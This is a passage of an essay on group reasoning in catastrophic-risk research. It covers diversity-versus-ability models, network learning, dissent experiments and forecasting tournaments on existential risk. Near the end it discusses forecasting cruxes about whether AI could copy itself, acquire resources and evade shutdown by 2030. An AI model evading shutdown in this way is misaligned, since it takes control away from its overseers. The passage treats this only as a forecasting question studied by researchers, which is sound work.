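The theorem also needs unlimited copies of each solver, so it describes a choice no employer ever faces. In Thompson's example, there are six solvers, and fifty random draws from them will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, and together they do no better than that solver alone.

Thompson also denied that diversity explained the simulation's results. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. But that measure compares the solvers' numbers position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, though both solvers look the same distances ahead. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different numbers as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. The wide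 range of methods helped, as Hong and Page had thought.

Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and proposes a rule for breaking ties. Romaniega replies that such a rule would only choose between the two second-best answers and never reach the best. Thompson seems to be right about the theorem but wrong about the simulation.

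The simulation has a different weakness, which is that its "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. Neighbouring points on a random ring have unrelated heights, so doing well on one ring gives a solver no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother by giving random heights to only some of the points and drawing straight lines between them. Solvers who did well on one smooth ring then tended to do well on others. Once the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, the best nine beat the random nine, though only narrowly. The random group did better again when there were more methods to choose from. With random points eight steps apart, for example, it beat the best group once solvers could look up to 24 points ahead.

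So the model favours experts when their skill carries over between problems and there are few methods to try, and favours a varied group when there are many methods. Researchers can't use it to determine which situation a real field is in. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

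The model also assumes that solvers can always tell a better answer from a worse one, which is a bigger problem for catastrophic-risk research. Romaniega let one member of a diverse group mistake a worse answer for a better one, just once. Another member could then reverse her move, and the group would stop there in disagreement. A less diverse group of able solvers who never made mistakes always found the best answer. His theorem is about as contrived as the one he attacks, since he allows mistakes only in the diverse group, but researchers who estimate extinction risk really can't tell whether a new estimate is better than the old one.

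Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, but thinks people with different approaches can still improve on each other's work by "baton-passing". That seems right for the parts of a problem that people can check, such as whether a model's code contains an error.

Hong and Page's solvers also agree about what counts as a good answer. In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) simulated scientists who judge research approaches by different but legitimate standards. In their main set-up, diverse communities outperformed uniform ones once the scientists disagreed about roughly 30% of the elements they were scoring. This happened only if all the scientists were in contact with each other and shared every approach they tried, including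 those they rejected, because an approach that is useless to one scientist may be useful to another. But Michelini and Osorio measured success by how satisfied the scientists were by their own standards, so a community could do well on this measure and still be wrong about the size of a risk.

### Why well-connected scientists can settle on the worse theory

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model from economics in which people learn about their options only by trying them. He found that scientists can be more reliable as a group when they know less about each other's results.

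In a simplified example, ten doctors have an old treatment that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures 51%. They know only that the new one cures either 51% or 49%. In each round, every doctor gives 100 patients whichever treatment she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. Each cure with the new treatment multiplies the odds in its favour by 51/49, and each failure divides them by the same amount.

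Suppose the doctors start out thinking there is a 50% to 70% chance that the new treatment is better. They all try it, on 1,000 patients altogether. About 3% of the time, 480 or fewer of these patients recover, through bad luck. If every doctor sees every result, even the most optimistic doctor's estimate drops from 70% to 32% or lower, and they all return to the old treatment. They never discover their mistake, because using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one.

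If the doctors are arranged in a ring, each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. The bad luck will probably affect some doctors more than others. A doctor who sees 153 recoveries among 300 patients becomes slightly more confident in the new treatment and keeps using it. Her later results can persuade her neighbours to return to it, and their results can then persuade their own neighbours.

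Zollman later illustrated this with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly. After that, few doctors took the bacterial theory of ulcers seriously, and Greek authorities fined the physician John Lykoudis for treating ulcers with antibiotics. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause ulcers. Zollman suggests that doctors might have found the cause sooner if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if a few of them had kept believing the bacterial theory. However, later historical research suggests that doctors had already abandoned the theory before Palmer's paper appeared. If so, the rapid spread of his result did little harm, and good historical examples of Zollman's effect may be hard to find.

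The effect is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a wider range of settings and found that the effect appears only when the problem is hard because the options differ little and data are scarce. If the doctors had to find out whether the new treatment cured 60% or 40% of patients, and the truth was 60%, the chance that fewer than half of 1,000 patients would recover would be less than one in a billion, so the doctors could safely share all their results.

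In Zollman's model, scientists get new results in every round. The model therefore fits the parts of catastrophic-risk research that people can study, such as how well crops grow in dim light. Where nobody can run a test, isolated groups will keep the opinions they started with.

Sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them can also mislead people. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes people who take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag of red and blue ones. Each announces which colour she thinks is more common. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but has heard three people say "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel her own draw, and the second announcement makes red more likely. So she says "red", the people after her reason in the same way, and nobody learns what she drew. The group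 can agree on the wrong colour even though everyone reasoned well and nobody felt pressure to conform. They could prevent this by showing each other their marbles.

But scientists can also correct a mistake by telling colleagues which theory they favour. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated sixteen scientists choosing between the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the newer theory that it takes up oxygen. Eight scientists observed how much gas a burning material absorbed, and eight observed how its mass changed, which was the evidence that favoured oxygen. When they shared only their beliefs about what each theory predicts, the gas observers continued to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. This worked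 because the mass observers were right. If they had been wrong, their mistake could have spread in the same way.

### Deadlines and interested dissenters

Slow communication delays agreement. Zollman found a robust trade-off between a community's reliability and how quickly it reaches agreement. Suppose one community settles a question in a year and is right 85% of the time, while another takes ten years and is right 95% of the time. The slower one is better only if each year of delay does less than about a ninetieth of the harm of a wrong answer. That may be true for a question about the distant future, but it is unlikely in the first weeks of a pandemic.

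Other ways of maintaining diversity have the same drawback. Scientists may hold very strong initial opinions, ignore some colleagues or favour evidence that supports their views, but Zollman notes that some of these habits are likely to split a community into hostile camps. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that such mechanisms do harm when they stop scientists from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

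The trade-off is less severe outside the models. Zollman's scientists can only test the option they believe is better, but a government can act on the majority's view and pay a minority to keep testing the alternative. This works best when the government can reverse its decision later.

The doctors in the example also report all their results honestly. Suppose instead that one of them owns shares in the old treatment and reports her tests of the new one only when fewer than 50 of the 100 patients in a batch recover. The batches she reports average 46 recoveries and 54 failures, a deficit of eight, while honestly reported batches average 51 recoveries and 49 failures, a surplus of two. If her colleagues take her reports at face value, each one cancels about four honest ones, without her inventing any results. Michelini and Osorio likewise assume that all their scientists' standards are legitimate,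 and leave standards distorted by financial incentives to future work.

A stubborn doctor who keeps testing an unpopular treatment and publishes every result helps her colleagues even when she is wrong, because they can learn from her data. A doctor who owns shares in the treatment may look just as independent, since her errors also differ from everyone else's. Colleagues could tell the two apart if every doctor had to register tests in advance and publish all the results.

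## Experiments on dissent and diversity in small groups

Experimenters can bring real people together, arrange for some of them to disagree, and check whether the group gets the right answer. This avoids relying on a mathematical modeler's assumptions about how people reason.

### Groups whose members know different things

In a hidden-profile experiment, each member knows facts that the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such study in 1985. The groups chose the best option 83% of the time when every member had all the facts, but only 18% of the time when the experimenters divided the facts among the members.

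*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used this method to test whether disagreement helps. Students in groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only six points about each candidate, so the best one appeared to have three good points and three bad ones, and the others four good and two bad. In a trial run, 87% of students who saw all the points picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who saw the partial list.

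The students first wrote down which candidate they preferred. The experimenters used these answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, then told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and asked for a unanimous decision.

| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
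| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

A dissenter may help a group even when she is wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They also brought up more about the best candidate, even when nobody had preferred him at first. One of the groups that agreed exchanged no facts. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

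The evidence that a dissenter helps is much weaker when she is wrong than when she is right. If one fewer of those 46 groups had succeeded, the difference from the groups that agreed would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level. Stasser and Titus looked for a similar benefit and did not find it. Groups they meant to split into two camps, both wrong, chose the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups they expected to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that dividing the facts often failed to produce the intended disagreement, which occurred in at most 15 of 57 groups. This explanation is reasonable, but the claim still rests mainly on one experiment. About three-quarters of the groups in which everyone disagreed and was wrong still chose badly.

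### Real dissenters and assigned ones

The Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. Janis wanted one at important meetings. A chair can easily appoint one, even when no one sincerely disagrees or those who do are afraid to speak. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate has the same effect as a sincere dissenter, and she describes her experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in Spirituality & Health.

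In the first experiment, participants sat at a table in fours, separated by partitions, and decided by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured less than $150,000. They read scripted messages that appeared to come from the others, including arguments for a much higher sum. For some participants, the person making these arguments seemed to believe them; for others, the experimenter seemed to have asked that person to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their original view.

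The second experiment used a management problem and compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants didn't know whether the first advocate believed her own arguments, knew that the second didn't, and knew that the third did. These differences had no effect. People proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter was sincere and nobody had asked her to argue. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't change her mind. Her article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's impossible to tell from it how large the advantage was.

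Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). This need not contradict Nemeth's second experiment, which compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. A devil's advocate could be better than none and still worse than a sincere dissenter. Schwenk and Nemeth also measured different outcomes. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and neither of her tasks had a correct answer, so she did not show that sincere dissent led to better decisions.

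It is still hard to see why people who were busy defending their first opinion would judge better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise the possibility that appointing a devil's advocate also gives the discussion a structure, and that this structure improves the group's judgment. This would fit the evidence that orderly procedures protect groups better than Janis's other remedies.

Two other experiments suggest that assigned dissent is useful. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, though they also had more emotional conflict. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two options over several rounds, to test whether they would keep putting money into a losing one. Groups did this less when their members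 had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate. A field could therefore commission critiques in addition to employing people who sincerely disagree, but commissioned critiques look like a poor replacement for those people. The same doubt applies to red teams whose members don't believe the objections they raise.

### Does a varied team perform better?

Members of a group can also differ in who they are, whatever their opinions. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation between diversity and performance, and 1 a perfect one. The last column of the table converts the correlations into chances, where 50% means no relation, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

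| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Correlation with performance | Chance that a team of above-average diversity performs above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level of education, type of degree | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Time in the job, function | 0.042 | 51.3% |

These effects are tiny, and all three are statistically significant only because there is so much data. The figure for demographic diversity may be too high, because the published studies contain only about a third as many significant negative correlations as expected.

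The correlations vary widely around the averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, which corresponds to chances between 45% and 57%. Diversity correlated somewhat more strongly with performance in research and development teams, at 0.058. These teams are the closest match to catastrophic-risk research in the data, but even for them the chance is only about 52%.

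Pluralists could fairly object that this is a poor test of their proposal. Hong and Page's solvers differ in how they search for an answer, whereas Wallrich and colleagues' category of cognitive diversity mostly covers education, and two people with the same degree may still approach a problem differently. The data on differences in personality and intelligence were inconclusive. Nearly half of the results also came from management teams, and the correlations cannot prove that diversity caused anything. Still, the results are discouraging for the idea that a field would become much more accurate merely by hiring from more university departments.

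### The costs of disagreement

In the experiment on choosing a pilot, disagreement made discussions about 70% longer. Eleven extra minutes are worth spending to choose a better pilot, but a 70% delay would matter in an emergency. The choice of procedure also affects speed. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions, but took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer an alternative plan.

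Disagreement can also turn into hostility. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) combined 268 samples of teams whose members had reported how much conflict they experienced. Team performance had a correlation of −0.09 with conflict over the work itself, −0.28 with personal conflict, −0.33 with conflict over who should do what, and −0.38 with conflict over status, although the last figure comes from only 15 samples.

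De Dreu and Weingart put the correlation between conflict over the work and team performance at −0.23 in 2003, but a larger review in 2012 put it at −0.01. The correlation also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations lie between −0.48 and 0.30, so in some teams such conflict accompanies better work. Conflict over the work was more harmful where it tended to occur together with personal conflict.

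Some of the apparent harm may come from how researchers collect the data. A failing team has more to argue about, and its members may remember more conflict because they failed. The correlation between conflict and performance was more negative when members rated their own performance and when researchers measured both at the same time. It was more favourable when the questionnaire asked about debates and discussions instead of conflicts and disagreements. Unlike the hidden-profile experiments, these studies can't separate the effect of disagreement itself from the effect of handling it badly.

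Varied teams also have some social drawbacks. Wallrich and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Triana and others of 94 studies on differences in personality, values and culture. Teams with larger differences had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together less well (−0.13). They also scored lower on a set of measures that includes attitudes such as trust and cohesion (−0.09), but performed about as well as other teams. In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues examined 38,304 teams and found that members of demographically diverse teams were more likely to sort each other into "us" and "them".

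The evidence on groupthink gives little reason to think that losing cohesion makes groups safer, although Janis would have expected it to. The kind of conflict seems to matter more. The students in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' study argued about an imaginary pilot, so nobody's standing depended on the outcome. When Cremer and Kemp criticised the field of existential risk studies, they were also arguing about who should control the money, and they lost friends over it. Their dispute resembles the conflicts over status and personality that are associated with poor performance.

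### Independent guesses and discussion

The evidence so far favours letting people argue before they decide, but discussion can remove the independence that makes an average of many guesses accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw every individual answer, and a control group saw neither.

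Seeing other people's answers made people more confident and brought their guesses closer together, but it didn't make the group as a whole more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, so an outsider who looked at the range was more likely to be misled.

Suppose, for example, that the true value is 10 and three people guess 6, 13 and 17, for an average of 12. Each then moves three-quarters of the way towards that average, making the new guesses 10.5, 12.25 and 13.25. The average is still 12, so it is no more accurate, but the members now nearly agree and the truth lies outside their range. By Hong and Page's equation, the members' average squared error has fallen by as much as the variance of their guesses. Each person's guess has improved, which may be why they felt more confident.

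Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can make a group's average estimate more accurate. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two kinds of network. The average reliably improved in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, but got worse in centralised networks, where one person was connected to everybody.

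Their explanation is that people with accurate guesses tend to revise them less. Suppose the truth is 10 and the guesses are 11, 14 and 20, with an average of 15. If the person who guessed 11 doesn't revise and the others move halfway towards the average, the guesses become 11, 14.5 and 17.5, and the average improves to 14.3. In a centralised group, where everyone listens to one person, the result depends heavily on who that person is. If the others move halfway towards the person who guessed 20, the average rises to 17.5, but if they move halfway towards the person who guessed 11, it falls to 13.

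Two other studies help explain why these experiments gave different results. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues, using a model that reproduces an earlier experiment, that whether influence helps depends on how varied and how accurate the first guesses are. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends jointly on the distribution of first guesses and how centralised the network is. A research field therefore can't expect its estimates to improve just because it copies the decentralised network.

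The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested discussion on harder questions. From 2011 to 2015, it took part in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, with thousands of volunteers forecasting events such as elections and conflicts. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that working in teams made forecasts more accurate, and *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, puts the teams' advantage at 23% in the first year. Teams of superforecasters, whom the project selected for their track records, did better still, although much of their extra advantage was due to the selection.

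The teams had safeguards that many committees lack. The organisers warned them about groupthink and encouraged them to question each other's reasoning. Each member submitted a personal forecast, so a doubter could lose an argument without having to change her forecast. Members also found out how accurate they had been, which gave them a reason to listen to colleagues who were often right.

### When nobody knows the answer

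Most of the tournament's questions had an answer within about a year. Researchers who study unprecedented risks rarely get such feedback. When superforecasters later debated existential risks with experts, nobody could score their long-range forecasts in time for them to learn from the results.

The hidden-profile experiments apply best when a group's members already have the relevant facts between them. To estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war, for example, a group needs to know about smoke, crops and trade, and few people know about all three. An argument may well bring out facts that members would otherwise not mention. But the students in the pilot experiment had every fact they needed between them, and could recognise the best candidate once they combined those facts. Experts on an unprecedented risk might share everything they know and still lack a crucial fact.

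Becker and colleagues' result is less likely to carry over to catastrophic-risk research, because it depends on accurate people keeping their estimates. Somebody guessing the number of calories in a meal may judge fairly well how much she knows about food, but somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may keep that estimate because she is stubborn or has already published it. Discussion would then move the average towards the most stubborn people's estimates, whether or not they were right. Lorenz and colleagues could detect unjustified confidence because they knew the answers, but in a field without known answers it could last for decades.

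Dissenters in the experiments also risked unusually little. The students in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' study received nine euros, spent about 100 minutes on the task and had no careers at stake. A researcher who disagrees with her field may have to do so for years, in front of people who review her papers and award her grants.

A sensible procedure would be to collect written estimates before anyone talks, have people argue about their reasons, and then let them revise their estimates in private. Publishing both sets of estimates would let outsiders see how much of the agreement existed before the discussion.

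## Forecasters and experts argue over existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has come closest to running a test like the airline-pilot experiment on the question of human extinction. The experimenters knew which pilot the students should choose, but nobody knows how likely extinction is. In 2022 the institute had 169 people argue for four months about the dangers facing humanity this century. In 2023 it brought back some of the sceptics to debate AI with people who feared it. Neither side persuaded the other in either study, but the second showed fairly clearly what they disagreed about.

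### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting events up to two years ahead. The rest were experts from universities, laboratories and think tanks, who worked on particular hazards or on existential risk in general. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that the hope was for the two groups to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and converge on good estimates.

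Everyone first made forecasts alone, which kept those estimates free of social influence. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups for a first debate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Participants could revise their forecasts after each debate.

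Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the winners. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments therefore suit existential risk badly. So the organisers included dozens of questions about the near future, and offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The bonuses gave participants a financial reason to pay attention to the other side.

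The table gives median estimates for events by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those hazards.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
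| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. But the two disagreements look almost equally large as ratios. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

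Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower if they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, because experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between the groups.

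People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how fragile the world is in general. If so, one person's estimates for the three hazards aren't independent pieces of evidence, whether they are high or low.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and some blamed the format. One wrote in the discussion of the institute's announcement that they had often learned from conversations but perhaps never from a comment thread. Another often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their own reasoning. Their team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and never felt like a team. A third suspected that strong group identities had made both sides stubborn. If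 so, this was a side effect of letting each side talk among themselves before they met.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their estimates can't be generalized to all AI researchers or nuclear specialists. The tournament was partly a debate between a community that already worried about extinction and people outside it.

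Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the disagreement. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after sharing their evidence for four months, but people may look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. Karger and his co-authors found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

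The overestimate is good evidence that these people misjudged opinion outside their own circle. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress would make the same forecasts. Superforecasters could also have looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and their later discovered mistakes about AI are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

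Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute hopes this skill may be an early sign of whose forecasts of the distant future are reliable. But a person with typical opinions can predict other people's forecasts just by assuming they agree with her, so the result may show only that very worried participants were in a minority.

### Scoring the near-term forecasts

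By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the third percentile.

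The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. This is expected, because averaging cancels errors that people don't share. The result is weak evidence for mixing experts with superforecasters, because the median of either group alone would also have cancelled many errors.

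Even so, the median forecast did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that predicted no change. Individuals didn't beat either rule. This counts less against the forecasts than it seems to, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. These rules do well on both kinds of question but would be of little use for a danger with no history.

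Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
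| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have solved this problem, because any average of 2.3% and 8.6% lies between them. The median expert had expected an AI to win gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, so both forecasts were too late. By Hong and Page's equation, disagreement helps an average when some people guess too high and others too low. The two groups had different training and openly disagreed, but they were wrong in the same direction.

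Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology.

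The experts gave the olympiad outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so they deserve more trust on that question. The other AI results also favor the experts, although all four largely reflect one surprise, the speed of progress in language models. These results do not resolve the larger dispute about long-run risk, because across all the settled questions the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of that risk.

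### The search for a crux

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. Alexander pointed out that they had discussed it alongside a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this suspicion with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

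The organisers chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who in the tournament had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

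The format fixed several of the tournament's faults. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators led most of these calls and stepped in when online discussions became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

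After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March.

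The participants' main job was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. The organisers wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. The participants produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much its answer would be expected to teach a person. Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI and C the event in the crux. The value of information is

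P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D measures how far a belief moves when it goes from *p* to *q*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A dramatic event therefore scores badly if the person thinks it almost certainly won't happen. In one of their examples, a woman puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%; otherwise it will fall to 15.7%. The formula, using base-10 logarithms, gives this crux a score of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the crux scores about 2% of that, which was good by the study's standards.

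A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer to agreement an answer would bring two people. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The estimates below are for a typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

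| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The researchers instead measured disagreement with logarithms, calculated an expected reduction of 5.35%, and applied that percentage to the original gap to get 21.48 points, a drop of 1.2. By either method, the best available evidence would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

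Resolving the crux could also widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael. If testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake's view would hardly change, but Yael would become more worried. They would come closer only if nothing alarming happened and Yael became less worried.

Some of this failure was unavoidable. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%, because it would then already have to be above 0.1%. So sceptics can't expect to learn much from any question. But a strong crux was still possible. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, and both would put it at 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They would disagree only about whether AI will transform the economy by then, and by 2030 their disagreement would be almost gone. The participants found no such crux,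 which suggests that they disagreed mainly about something other than the next few years.

The most uncomfortable result for a reader interested in groupthink is that each side thought it would learn most from whether its own people changed their minds. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the sceptics' most informative one was whether superforecasters would become much more worried, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate at all if those researchers had done so.

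This could be pressure to conform, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of good new evidence. That is sensible, but it would still let a shared error last a long time, since every member could be waiting for the others to notice it first.

### What they disagreed about

The debate did show that the two sides disagreed about when AI might do terrible harm. Both saw a substantial chance that it would eventually cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people. Both also expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned.

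| When AI first causes such harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

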